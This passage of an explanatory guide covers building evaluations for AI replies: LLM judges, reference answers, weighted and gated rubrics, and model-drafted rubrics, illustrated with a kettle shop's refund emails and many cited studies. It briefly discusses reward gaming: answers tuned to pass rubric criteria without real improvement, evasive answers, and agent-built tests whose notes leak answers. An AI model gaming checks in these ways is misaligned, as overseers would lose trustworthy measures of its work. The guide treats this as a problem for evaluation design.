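| Natural, grammatical language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Absence of invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from people's. The gap was smaller for meeting the task's requirements, which the researchers treat as the only criterion with a verifiable answer.

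Averaging more judges helped, but not enough to match a human rater on every criterion. On language, the average of all five judges correlated at about 0.38 with the average of two human raters, compared with about 0.43 for the remaining human rater. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall short on the first two criteria. On meeting the task's requirements, two judges were enough to match a person.

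Averaging judges' scores works better when the judges make different mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings of sentiment and toxicity by more than a third. But if all the judges score long replies too highly, adding another with the same bias won't correct it. Human-rated examples give the judges some information about what people want.

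A shared reference can also make judges agree more. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, RefEval raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4% and also improved the judges' accuracy. But if the shop gave all its judges reply C as the reference, their agreement might rise only because they all favoured long replies.

### Choosing the examples

Three examples are a reasonable start. When Mukherjee and colleagues went from two examples to three, the correlation rose only from 0.178 to 0.184. Huynh and colleagues cut the 10 to 18 graded essays in existing marking guides to one high, one medium and one low. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one essay question and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on a third.

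The examples for the first two questions came with explanations of their scores, but those for the third did not. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores, although the rubrics also differed. This seems plausible, because a grader can learn from an explanation which feature of an example to look at. It also fits Sadler's advice to keep graded work together with the reasons for each grade. The support manager has already written her reasons for failing replies, so the shop can include them with little extra work.

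Clear examples are the safest way to show what each score means. Vaugrante and Hagendorff favoured sentences that human raters agreed on and whose average rating was close to a point on the scale. But a clear 1 and a clear 5 won't help a judge decide whether reply A deserves a 2 or a 3 for tone, which determines whether the shop sends it. The shop could add one reply from just above the pass mark and one from just below, once its managers have agreed on both scores and written down their reasons. They shouldn't use a reply they disagree about, because the judge would treat one manager's opinion as settled.

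The person who sets the standard should approve the examples, but a reply shouldn't become the reference just because a respected colleague wrote it. Feng and colleagues had people compare each professional text with outputs from three models, without knowing which was which. In 10.5% of cases, a model's output won and replaced the professional text as the reference. The shop could test reply C the same way before building a grader around it.

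Software can choose demonstrations too. For untrained judges, Mukherjee and colleagues used a rule that took the shortest available answers first while rotating through the different scores. This keeps the prompt short and shows a range of quality, but it could bias a judge toward short answers. However the shop chooses its examples, it should not also use them to test the judge, because the judge could just repeat the scores it was shown.

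Many requests have more than one good answer. If the answers are short, the shop can list them all, though it will probably miss some. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, researchers noticed that many models kept giving valid synonyms that were missing from the answer lists. A person should check such answers before adding them, since models can also share a mistake.

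Longer replies are harder to cover with references. Shi and colleagues put three references in one prompt and asked the judge which output best matched any of them. Accuracy on four datasets was 74.8%, below the 77.0% that RefMatch achieved with a single reference. Running the judge separately with each reference and taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 77.9%.

Voting reduces the effect of any one reference's quirks, but it could work badly if the references represent different styles. Suppose the shop accepts both brisk and chatty replies and has one brisk reference and two chatty ones. A good brisk draft could lose two votes to one against a chatty draft that is no better. The shop would do better to write down what its brisk and chatty replies have in common, such as the correct refund limit and clear return instructions, and tell the judge to ignore the rest.

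## Writing and scoring a rubric

A list of what the kettle shop's good replies have in common is the start of a rubric. The shop still has to decide how much each item matters, what evidence graders may use and how to combine their answers into a score. These choices can change which reply scores highest, even if everyone agrees about what each reply contains.

Suppose an employee writes four criteria and gives each one a numerical weight that reflects its importance. A grader then answers yes or no to each criterion for each of the three original drafts.

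| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives the refund limit as 30 days | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reply says the money will arrive in 5 to 7 business days | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reply says what happens next | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reply is friendly | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

All three replies pass the third criterion because they say the customer will get her money. This is a generous reading, since none of them tells her what to do with the kettle, so the criterion will need revising.

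### Four ways to add up the same answers

The simplest method is to give one point per criterion. IBM's documentation for its Orchestrate agent platform describes an LLM judge that passes or fails each criterion separately, with the average as the overall score. A and B tie at 3 out of 4 under this method, because A loses as much for being curt as B loses for getting the policy wrong.

The weights break the tie. A earns 10 of the 11 available points and B earns 6. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a test of AI models on legal and financial questions, used a formula that also allows for penalties:

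score = total weight of the criteria that the response meets ÷ total of the positive weights

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so a response that meets it loses points. If the shop adds "The reply promises something outside the policy" with a weight of −5, B's score falls from 6/11 to 1/11.

The penalty distinguishes a false statement from a missing one, though it may look unfair that B now loses 5 points twice for one sentence. Without the penalty, B would score 6/11, the same as a version that didn't mention the refund limit, although that version would do less harm. With the penalty, B scores 1/11 and the other version still scores 6/11.

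The result also depends on whether the shop penalizes a fault or rewards its absence. Suppose it instead awards 5 points if "the reply promises nothing outside the policy". B then scores 6/16, or 38%, rather than 9%, and a blank email scores 5/16 because it promises nothing.

Akyürek and colleagues have a second formula that removes this difference by measuring how far a response is from the worst possible total. B's total of 1 is 6 points above the worst total of −5, and the range is 16 points, so B scores 38% again. They use this formula to compare models on one category of criteria at a time, because the first formula would divide by zero if a category contained only penalties. The second formula would also give the blank email 31%, so the first suits the shop better.

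Finally, the shop can make a criterion a gate, which a reply must pass whatever its other scores.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per criterion | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 | 10/11 | 6/11 | 11/11 |
| Weights and a 5-point penalty for promises outside the policy | 10/11 | 1/11 | 11/11 |
| Weights and a gate on the refund limit | 10/11 | Fail | 11/11 |

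C gets full marks every time, even though it rambles, because the employee forgot to list length in the rubric. No formula can deduct points for a fault the rubric doesn't include.

### Why weighted totals hide failures

Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* describes a scoring method for Foundry, its platform for building AI agents. An LLM judge rates each criterion from 1 to 5, and software converts the weighted average to a score between 0 and 1. If a judge using the shop's weights gave B a 1 for the refund limit and a 5 for everything else, B would average 3.2 out of 5, and a shop that required an average of at least 3 would send it.

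In November 2026 Microsoft listed three common problems that companies had with weighted 1-to-5 rubrics. One was "compensation masking on binary checklists", in which high marks on other criteria offset a failure on a requirement the team considers non-negotiable, so the total hides it.

The masking gets worse as a rubric grows. With the shop's four yes-or-no criteria, a reply that fails only on the refund limit scores 55%. If the shop adds 16 minor criteria worth 2 points each, such as using the customer's name, the same reply can score 38/43, or 88%. A reply that gives the correct limit but misses three of the minor criteria scores 86%, so no pass mark could accept it and reject the reply that fails on the limit.

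Foundry therefore offers a pass/fail checklist, and a response must pass every applicable check. Teams can still choose 1-to-5 ratings, but weights are now optional. Microsoft had found that tuning weights for 10 to 20 criteria delayed companies' first evaluations, and that the effective weights shifted whenever a criterion didn't apply. If the shop's third criterion didn't apply to an email, for example, the refund limit's share of the total would rise from 45% to 56%.

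tianpan.co's *The Eval Rubric That Weighted Tone Next to Correctness* (2026) defends gates on the grounds that a rubric shouldn't allow trades that the product team would refuse. No sensible shop would accept a false refund policy in return for a warmer greeting. The post adds that the gate needs a yes-or-no question, because on a 1-to-5 scale a judge can call a wrong answer "mostly correct" if it contains enough qualifications. It accepts that this loses information about borderline cases, such as a reply that gives the limit as "about a month".

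It also calls for judges to score a hedged wrong answer lower than a blunt one. This is more debatable, because a customer who reads "I think it's 60 days" might at least check.

Gates also make the grader's mistakes more harmful. If a grader wrongly fails a good reply on 3% of checks, one gate will fail 3% of perfect replies, and ten gates will fail 26% if the mistakes are independent. This is a good reason to save gates for faults that would stop the shop from sending a reply.

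Even with a gate on each reply, an average over many replies can hide failures. A version of the assistant that writes 95 perfect replies and 5 that score zero for giving the wrong limit averages 95%. A version that writes 100 replies like A, all of which pass the gate, averages 91%. The shop should report the share of replies that fail the gate separately.

Foundry's safety rubrics also record separately whether the agent did something forbidden, such as disclosing another customer's data, and whether it refused a legitimate request. Averaging the two results could make an agent that refused every refund look reasonably good, because it would never promise a refund outside the policy.

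### Yes-or-no questions and 1-to-5 scales

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of open-ended Chinese legal questions, allows only yes-or-no criteria. Its LLM judge marks whether a response meets each criterion, without rating how fully it does so or calculating the score. Microsoft's *Let the LLM Judge, Let Code Do the Math* describes a similar change by a team that had been asking a model how big a piece of work was. The answers became more consistent when the model filled in a checklist and code calculated the total.

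Storing the separate answers also lets the shop change the weights without grading anything again. All four rows of the scoring table come from the same yes-or-no answers, apart from the extra check for the penalty.

But some qualities come in degrees. If tone is pass or fail, a barely polite reply scores the same as one that delights the customer, and the kettle shop can't tell whether a new version of its assistant is warmer. A scale records the difference if graders agree on what the numbers mean. Microsoft's *Apply evaluation rubrics for consistent scoring* recommends that people score the same responses separately, discuss any scores that differ by more than one point, since one person may have been thinking about completeness and another about accuracy, and then clarify the rubric. The shop would need to discuss one-point differences too, because a single point for tone can decide whether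 it sends a reply.

A rubric writer can turn a question of amount into a yes-or-no question by setting a minimum number. One PRBench criterion requires a response about a bank's cash reserves to give at least three numerical warning signs. Graders should find this easier to apply than "gives enough warning signs", but a response with two excellent signs earns no credit for this criterion.

A rubric can also combine different kinds of criteria. *Autorubric* supports yes-or-no questions, ordered levels and unordered categories. The shop could use a yes-or-no question for the refund limit, a scale for tone, and categories to record whether the reply approves the refund, refuses it or asks for more information.

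### One rubric for all emails or one for each

The shop can apply its four criteria to almost any refund request, so it can compare scores from month to month. But a reply can pass all four without answering the customer. If she asks to exchange her kettle for a toaster, a rubric written for her email could check that the reply deals with the exchange. Snorkel AI, which develops data for AI systems, describes a spectrum from general criteria that a team can reuse to criteria for a single task, which allow more detailed feedback.

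Chen and colleagues used both kinds. Their legal experts first agreed on standards for eight common situations, such as urgent legal procedures and questions that lack important facts. They then wrote a rubric for each question, combining criteria based on these standards with others about the facts of the case. Every criterion belongs to one of six categories, including legal accuracy, completeness and safety, so the researchers can compare models' strengths across questions with otherwise very different rubrics.

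Three experts worked on each question, and each received between $44 and $74 for writing a reference answer and a rubric. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000. The final test has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria, so the cost was about $237 per final question, or $12.50 per criterion.

Spending $237 to grade one email is too expensive for a kettle shop. It would be cheaper to write special rubrics only for emails that have already caused trouble, and Foundry's task-level rubrics are meant for this. In Microsoft's example, a reviewer flags a refund response that left out the 30-day deadline and the 5-to-7-day processing time, and the team tests whether the next version makes the same mistake. The shop could also write a template once, such as "The reply says that the purchase is [inside/outside] the refund limit", and have software choose the right word from the date of purchase.

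Directly comparing scores from different rubrics can be misleading. Dividing scores by the available points puts a 10-item rubric and a 30-item rubric on the same scale, but it doesn't make them equally hard. It is safer to compare two versions of the assistant on the same emails.

### How professionals wrote thousands of criteria

Akyürek and colleagues took their scoring method from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. HealthBench has 5,000 tasks based on conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped create it. Their own benchmark, PRBench, covers law and finance, with 1,100 tasks, 19,356 criteria and 182 experts. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience.

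Each expert wrote a question that they, their colleagues or their clients might really ask, then wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for the answer. The expert had to place each criterion in one of six levels before choosing its weight. A response that didn't meet a "critically important" criterion, worth 8 to 10 points, would fail to answer the question. "Important" criteria are worth 4 to 7 points and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3. The other three levels are penalties that mirror these. Choosing the level first probably makes the weights more consistent, because it is easier to decide whether a requirement is essential than whether it deserves a 7 or an 8.

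One question came from a lawyer in New Hampshire whose client had filmed a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested the client in his driveway, and he now faced a charge of wiretapping because the video had sound. The lawyer wanted to know how to fight the charge before trial. The rubric included these criteria:

| What the response does | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
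| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the leading case in that federal circuit | Critically important | +10 |
| Notes that New Hampshire's wiretapping law differs from Massachusetts's | Important | +5 |
| Suggests presenting the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | Slightly important | +3 |
| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | Detrimental | −4 to −7 |

The experts had to follow five rules. Each criterion had to be correct, test only one thing, contain all the information a grader needs, and have a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect response without repeating one another.

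The published samples show how hard these rules are to follow. In the wiretapping rubric, three of the most heavily weighted criteria concern the officer's lack of any reasonable expectation of privacy, in slightly different legal terms, so one good paragraph could satisfy all three. In the rubric about cash reserves, one 10-point criterion requires four separate steps, and a response with three of them scores the same on it as a response with none.

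A second expert reviewed each rubric, and software checked it against the rules. Independent experts then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This suggests that the individual criteria are sound, but experts who judge criteria one at a time aren't looking for missing ones, and they can approve every item in a rubric that gives far too many points to one argument.

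All this work does give detailed results. When Akyürek and colleagues grouped the criteria by the skill they tested, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on advanced corporate and international tax law and Grok-4 scored 0.16. Both models are now old, but a law firm choosing between them for tax work would have learned much more from these figures than from an overall score.

### Repairing a vague criterion

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight ways in which rubrics fail, based on a study of 85 rubrics. The criterion "The reply says what happens next" fails in several of these ways. It is vague, because one manager might pass reply A for saying when the money will arrive, while another might fail it for not mentioning the kettle. On the first manager's reading it is also redundant, because A has already earned 3 points for the same sentence about the money.

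The support manager had a better version after reading twenty replies: "If the shop wants the item back, the reply says how to return it." But a grader still doesn't know which items the shop wants back or which instructions are correct. Qi and colleagues call such a criterion "ungrounded", because the grader has to check a fact that the rubric doesn't supply. The shop could supply the missing facts by writing, "If the item cost £20 or more, the reply tells the customer to post it back with the attached label."

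This would be too rigid if customers could also return items in person, since it would fail a reply that correctly told them so. The shop might end up with this:

> If the item cost £20 or more, the reply tells the customer to post it back with the attached label or bring it to the shop. Judge only the text of the reply. If the item cost less than £20, mark this criterion "not applicable".

The second sentence is a rule about evidence. Without it, a grader might pass a reply because the customer could find the instructions on the label or on the shop's website. The shop could also have the grader quote the words each verdict is based on, so that anyone can check it quickly. Snorkel AI recommends collecting graders' reasons partly because they help a team check the rubric itself.

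If the kettle cost £35, reply A now scores 8/11, B 4/11 and C 9/11, before any penalty or gate. Reply D, the 38-word draft that told the customer to post the kettle back, scores 11/11.

The criterion "The reply is friendly" needs an example rather than a longer definition. The shop can write "The reply is at least as friendly as this one" and attach a reply that its managers agree is barely friendly enough.

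Length is the easiest to fix. The shop can add "The reply has at most 100 words" and have code count the words. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) also uses code to check requirements such as format and word count, and uses an LLM to judge qualities such as tone and depth of reasoning. If length is worth 1 point, D gets 12/12, while A and C tie at 9/12, one because it is curt and the other because it rambles.

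### What detail adds and what it leaves out

The repaired criterion is several times longer than the original. Some evidence from education suggests that this kind of effort makes grading more consistent. In *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially when they score each criterion separately, deal with a specific topic and come with examples or training for the markers. It is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the wording, since examples and training teach markers a good deal that isn't in the rubric.

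Jonsson and Svingby also concluded that rubrics alone don't make judgements valid. Markers can agree closely on scores that measure the wrong thing. Something like this may have happened in JudgmentBench, where lawyers' rubric scores barely reflected the intended differences between documents.

Detail seems to help most when it gives graders information they lack, as the official answers did in Lin's experiment. By this logic, the £20 threshold is worth including because no grader could guess it, but three more sentences about friendliness probably aren't worth adding.

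Detailed criteria can also separate good outputs from excellent ones. In an example from Li and colleagues, coarse criteria produce high scores that are hard to tell apart. They suggest replacing a question such as "Is the code correct?" with one about whether the code handles unusual inputs efficiently. On their detailed rubrics, even the large model Qwen3-235B averaged only about 0.6. That score leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't show that the extra requirements matter to anyone, since the shop could lower all its scores by requiring every reply to mention the colour of the kettle.

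Chen and colleagues checked their rubrics more directly. They graded answers from three Qwen models of different sizes and looked for faults in a rubric if a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one or if good and bad answers got similar scores. They dropped questions that still didn't separate the answers well. This method takes little effort and helps find vague criteria. But it assumes that the larger model usually gives the better answer, so the researchers had to distinguish faulty rubrics from cases where the larger model had made a mistake.

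Specific criteria leave things out. Qi and colleagues found that 47% of the rubrics written by people lacked a criterion for at least one expected requirement, 63% tested the wrong thing or were unnecessarily strict, and 53% contained subjective terms with nothing to anchor them. These figures are rough, because the percentages match counts out of just 19 rubrics and the annotators agreed least about what was too strict. They still suggest that experts often miss something or rule out acceptable answers, even when they write carefully.

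Such faults may do only modest damage. Qi and colleagues compared LLM judges' choices with people's preferences in two collections of rubrics. Rubrics averaged 3.66 kinds of fault where the judge and the person disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed, and the correlation between faults and disagreement was only 0.162. Obvious faults are worth fixing, but a team can start grading before its rubric is perfect.

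The shop can recover some of the lost coverage by ending its rubric with a broad question: "Is there any other reason not to send this reply?" Graders will interpret the question differently, so the answer shouldn't affect the total, but a "yes" should send the reply to the support manager. A grader could then use it to object to reply C's remark that choosing a kettle is harder than it looks, which no other criterion covers. If graders keep raising the same objection, the manager can write a criterion for it.

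## Rubrics drafted by language models

The kettle shop can use broad objections to find new criteria for its general rubric, but difficult emails may need rubrics of their own. Having experts write these is expensive, as the cost of LexRubric showed. A language model can draft a rubric in seconds, and an expert can probably correct a reasonable draft faster than she could write one. How much correction the draft needs depends partly on what the model was given to work from.

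### Drafting from the prompt alone

The simplest method is to show a model the question and ask for criteria. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tried this on questions from HealthBench, the health test with physician-written rubrics. They told a small model, Qwen3-14B, to act as a physician and write criteria with positive points for good behaviour and negative points for faults.

One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' rubric gives points for telling her that the staff can help stabilise her while she waits for transport, and deducts 10 points for advising manoeuvres that someone in labour cannot perform on herself. The model's rubric gives points for recommending a transfer and listing warning signs, which is sensible advice but would apply to almost any difficult birth.

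The model also mistakenly gave negative points to good behaviour in five of its ten criteria, such as −5 for avoiding home treatment without professional care. The judge adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets, so a perfect answer would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. If this error happened often, it would help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

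A rubric drafted from a single prompt also tends to reflect a single point of view. In an example from *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The model's rubric gives 3 points for listing them all. When Fu and colleagues had a model write criteria in turn as a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist, the pooled rubric gave 3 points for admitting that the request was impractical. Pooled rubrics beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points across five models and three tests of picking the better answer. The kettle shop could have a model write criteria as a customer, a support manager and someone who handles returned parcels.

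### Learning from experts' rubrics

Dhole and Agichtein mainly propose giving the model rubrics that experts have already written for similar questions. Software finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection and puts their rubrics in the prompt. They compared this with using 20 random rubrics and with two ways of training the model on physicians' rubrics.

| How the model drafted its rubrics | Similarity to physicians' criteria | Agreement with physicians' rubrics on scores |
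|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| With random rubrics as examples | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| With rubrics for similar questions | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| The same, without reasoning first | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| After training to reproduce physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 |

A value of 1 would mean identical criteria in the middle column and identical rankings of answers in the last one. Rubrics for similar questions worked best as examples, but much of their advantage appeared only when the model wrote without reasoning first. The model did reason first when it had random examples, so the fairest comparison is between 0.466 and 0.495, a small gain.

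Training the model to reproduce physicians' rubrics made its rubrics closer to theirs in wording, but further from theirs in meaning, than prompting alone did. Reinforcement learning that partly rewarded similarity made the model's criteria more like the physicians', but its scores agreed less with theirs.

Retrieving similar rubrics also made the model repeat criteria. For the woman in labour, its rubric gave 10 points for advising a transfer and took off 10 for failing to stress one, so the same advice counted twice. The kettle shop's main obstacle is that it has no collection of rubrics to search. It could start one with the rubrics its manager writes for emails that have caused trouble.

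### Testing drafts against each other and against answers

In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics without using any expert rubrics. The model first learned the format from about 207,000 model-written examples. It then wrote eight rubrics for each new question, and a second model wrote an answer to suit each rubric. Each answer was scored against all eight rubrics, and a rubric received a higher reward if its answer also scored well on the others. The idea is that a narrow rubric produces a narrow answer, which will score poorly on the other rubrics.

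On 700 questions with expert rubrics, the largest GenRubric model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.457 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.434 for the much larger GPT-5.2. Among the three answers that each expert rubric rated highest, the correlations were only 0.179 and 0.171. Such similar answers are hard for any method to rank, but a team whose assistant is already good needs to compare answers like these. Eight drafts from the same model can also all omit the same thing. If none of them mentions how to return the kettle, no answer will lose points for leaving it out.

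Rubricon, a method from the company Handshake AI, instead improves a draft by testing it on answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model write five drafts and calculate an "edge" for each criterion:

edge = share of a stronger model's answers that pass − share of a weaker model's answers that pass

If four of five answers from the stronger model pass and one of three from the weaker model does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge, fills gaps with criteria from the rejected drafts, and checks that the rubric covers everything the task explicitly asks for. Next, a model writes bad answers that the rubric might miss, a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists their faults, and the model turns them into criteria. Rubricon repeats this process with an answer written to satisfy every criterion, this time looking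 for omissions. Finally, it removes criteria that an evasive answer could pass and those with an edge below −0.10.

Choosing the best of five drafts raised average agreement with expert rubrics on four benchmarks only from 0.359 to 0.364. The largest single gain came from writing bad answers, which raised agreement from 0.362 to 0.388. Removing weak criteria then raised it from 0.395 to 0.408 and shortened the average rubric from 31 criteria to about 27. After a second round, agreement reached 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method.

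The kettle shop could use only the most useful step, which is to ask a model for a reply that meets every criterion but that no shop should send. A reply hinting that the customer broke her kettle, for example, would reveal a gap in the current rubric.

Removing criteria automatically is riskier because it assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect. Suppose three of the stronger model's five replies exceed the shop's 100-word limit, while all three of the weaker model's replies meet it. The length criterion then has an edge of 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.60, and Rubricon would delete it.

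### Three ways to judge a draft

If an expert has written rubrics for some questions, a team can compare a model's rubrics for those questions with the expert's before trusting the model to write the rest. One way is to find the closest expert criterion for each drafted one, and the closest drafted criterion for each expert one. The measured overlap depends heavily on what counts as a match. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, got overlap scores of around 0.5 with one definition and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

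Another way is to grade the same answers with both rubrics and see whether the scores agree, as the studies of GenRubric and Rubricon did. This tests how the rubrics work in practice, but two rubrics can agree even if they check for different things. Suppose the kettle shop's replies with the right refund limit also tend to thank the customer, because a better model wrote them. A rubric that only checked for thanks would rank the shop's replies much as the manager does, but adding "thank you" to a reply with the wrong limit wouldn't correct it.

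Skalnes and colleagues therefore propose changing the answers. In their method, interventional transfer, a model edits an answer to pass or fail every criterion in one rubric, making as few changes as it can. A judge then grades the edited answer with the other rubric. For edits based on the drafted rubric, the two measures are:

gain = (expert criteria passed after the edit − expert criteria passed before) ÷ expert criteria failed before

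loss = (expert criteria failed after the edit − expert criteria failed before) ÷ expert criteria passed before

Suppose the manager's rubric has ten criteria and a reply passes six. A model edits the reply to satisfy its own rubric, and the new version passes seven of the manager's criteria. The gain is (7 − 6) ÷ 4, or 25% of the criteria the original failed. Another edit makes the original reply fail the model's rubric, and that version passes only two of the manager's criteria. The loss is (6 − 2) ÷ 6, or 67% of the criteria the original passed.

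### Better at spotting decline than guiding improvement

In their October 2026 study, Skalnes and colleagues used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes. Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each drafted a rubric for every question. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote answers and edited them to suit the drafted rubrics, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them with the expert rubric. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, editing answers to suit the expert rubric and grading them with the drafted ones.

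| Edit to the answer | Grading rubric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the drafted rubric | Expert | 11% gain with Opus 5's rubrics, no clear gain with the others |
| Fail the drafted rubric | Expert | 55% to 70% loss |
| Satisfy the expert rubric | Drafted | Clear gain only on Qwen's rubrics |
| Fail the expert rubric | Drafted | 40% to 65% loss |

Older measures had missed this asymmetry. They gave all three models middling marks, between 0.3 and 0.75, with few clear differences between them.

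This is probably because GPT-5.6-Terra's answers already met the obvious requirements, which physicians and models both tend to list. The criteria that the answers failed were more unusual, and physicians and models had different ideas about those. Drafted criteria that an answer initially passed were indeed more similar to the experts' criteria (around 4.5 out of 9 on average) than those it failed (around 3.5).

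The size of the losses is less informative than it looks, because edits to fail the drafted rubric cut answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that has lost more than half its text will fail most rubrics. However, a similar pattern appeared when Skalnes and colleagues changed one criterion at a time, which left the length much the same. Fixing a failed drafted criterion improved the expert verdicts only 13% to 18% of the time, while breaking one that the answer had passed made them worse 43% to 53% of the time. The asymmetry also held for answers from most other models, though not for those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

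Suppose the kettle shop rewrites its assistant's instructions and the average score on a drafted rubric falls from 85% to 60%. The shop should stop and read some replies, because a large fall probably means something has gone wrong. A fall of a point or two is weaker evidence, since about half of the single faults in the study did not change the expert rubric's score. If the score rises from 85% to 95%, the shop has learned very little about whether the manager would prefer the new replies.

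Drafted rubrics can still be useful targets for training a weak model. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to score well on Rubricon's rubrics. On 500 HealthBench questions left out of its training, its score under the physicians' rubrics rose by 20.5%. This is compatible with the results for GPT-5.6-Terra, because a small model probably still fails many requirements that everyone would list. Rubricon's model also had a physician's answer to each question when it drafted the rubric. A drafted rubric may therefore help the shop fix a poor assistant but become less useful as a target once the obvious faults are gone.

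### When a rubric prefers the model's writing

A rubric drafted by a model can also favor the wrong text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that researchers at Meta removed sections such as introductions and conclusions from published computer science papers and had models write replacements of about the same length. Without a rubric, LLM judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the model's version scored higher every time.

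The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency, and to penalize the human authors for leaving things out on purpose. An author might keep the details of an experiment out of the introduction because they belong later, but a checklist of everything the paper contains will count them as missing. Reply C would benefit from the same mistake if the kettle shop's rubric gave a point for explaining that weekends aren't business days.

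Meta's researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. They used 52 examples from 13 papers, eight for making the changes and five for checking them. Over seven rounds, the experts' sections on the five checking papers went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76. The researchers then trained a Qwen model to write sections that scored well on the new rubrics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on the wider project, presents this training as a way to make research agents communicate better.

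The human check consisted of only 38 blind judgements. The researchers made 18 of them, on sections of their own papers, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. Readers of short stories made the other 20 and preferred the trained model 19 times. The training therefore probably improved the writing. But all 38 judgements compared two versions of the model, so they don't show whether readers prefer the experts' sections to the model's. The new rubrics assume that they do, which is reasonable for published papers but wouldn't be for reply C.

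The method also worked less well on Wikipedia articles. Training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10.

### How much direction a model needs

Language models can write other parts of an evaluation besides the rubric. Li and colleagues at Meta had an AI agent create tests for other agents, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. When the agent chose the subject itself, its test was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. An LLM reviewer found that some of the agent's tasks had notes attached to the evidence that revealed the answers.

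The researchers also had the agent build a test of whether authors' replies to reviewers resolve the reviewers' objections. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a person's one-sentence description of the aim, and 65.9 on the version for which a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. A harder test isn't necessarily better, since an agent can lower scores by setting impossible tasks, but Li and colleagues had five LLM judges check each version for such faults. They ran very few tests, and the detailed specification came with better sources, so it is hard to say whether the specification or the sources helped more.

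The kettle shop's equivalent of the single sentence is "write a rubric for refund replies." The shop could instead give the model the refund policy and the twenty replies that the manager passed or failed, with her reasons, including the missing return instructions.

### What an expert should review

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review drafted rubrics, even those from their own method. The manager's most important job is to find what the draft is missing. She should list her own requirements before opening it. Otherwise she may only polish it, as the teaching chatbot's experts did with theirs.

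An employee can catch faults in the scoring before the manager sees the draft rubric by adding up the points for a reply she considers ideal. If the reply doesn't get nearly full marks, the rubric may have a penalty with the wrong sign, as the one for the woman in labour did, or a requirement that doesn't matter. He should also score a deliberately bad reply, look for criteria that reward the same sentence twice, and check every number against the shop's policy, since a model that hasn't seen the policy may invent a refund limit.

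The manager should then look closely at the criteria that the assistant's current replies fail. If the shop uses the rubric as a target, the assistant will change most to meet these, and in the study by Skalnes and colleagues such criteria were the least likely to matter to the experts. For each one, she can ask whether she would mind if the replies never met it. Some will be useful requirements that she had forgotten.

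She can test the whole draft rubric the same way. A model edits ten replies to satisfy the rubric while keeping them under 100 words, and she compares each with the original without knowing which is which. If she doesn't usually prefer the edited replies, the shop shouldn't use the rubric as a target yet.

Deciding which criteria should be gates is a better use of the manager's time than fine-tuning the weights, which can wait. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) describes a survey in which 84 thesis supervisors weighted 35 criteria, often quite differently from an AI grading system's defaults. When the system used the supervisors' weights to grade 80 German-language theses, its agreement with human grades did not improve significantly.

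## Choosing automated metrics

One item in the kettle shop's rubric requires no judgement, because code can check whether a reply has at most 100 words. Code can just as easily compute many other quantities, which may describe the text itself, its similarity to a reference answer, the state of the world after the assistant has acted, or what customers do next. Here is how reply B, the pleasant draft with the wrong refund limit, would do on one metric of each kind.

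| What the metric describes | Example | Result for reply B |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The reply has at most 100 words | Pass, with 37 words |
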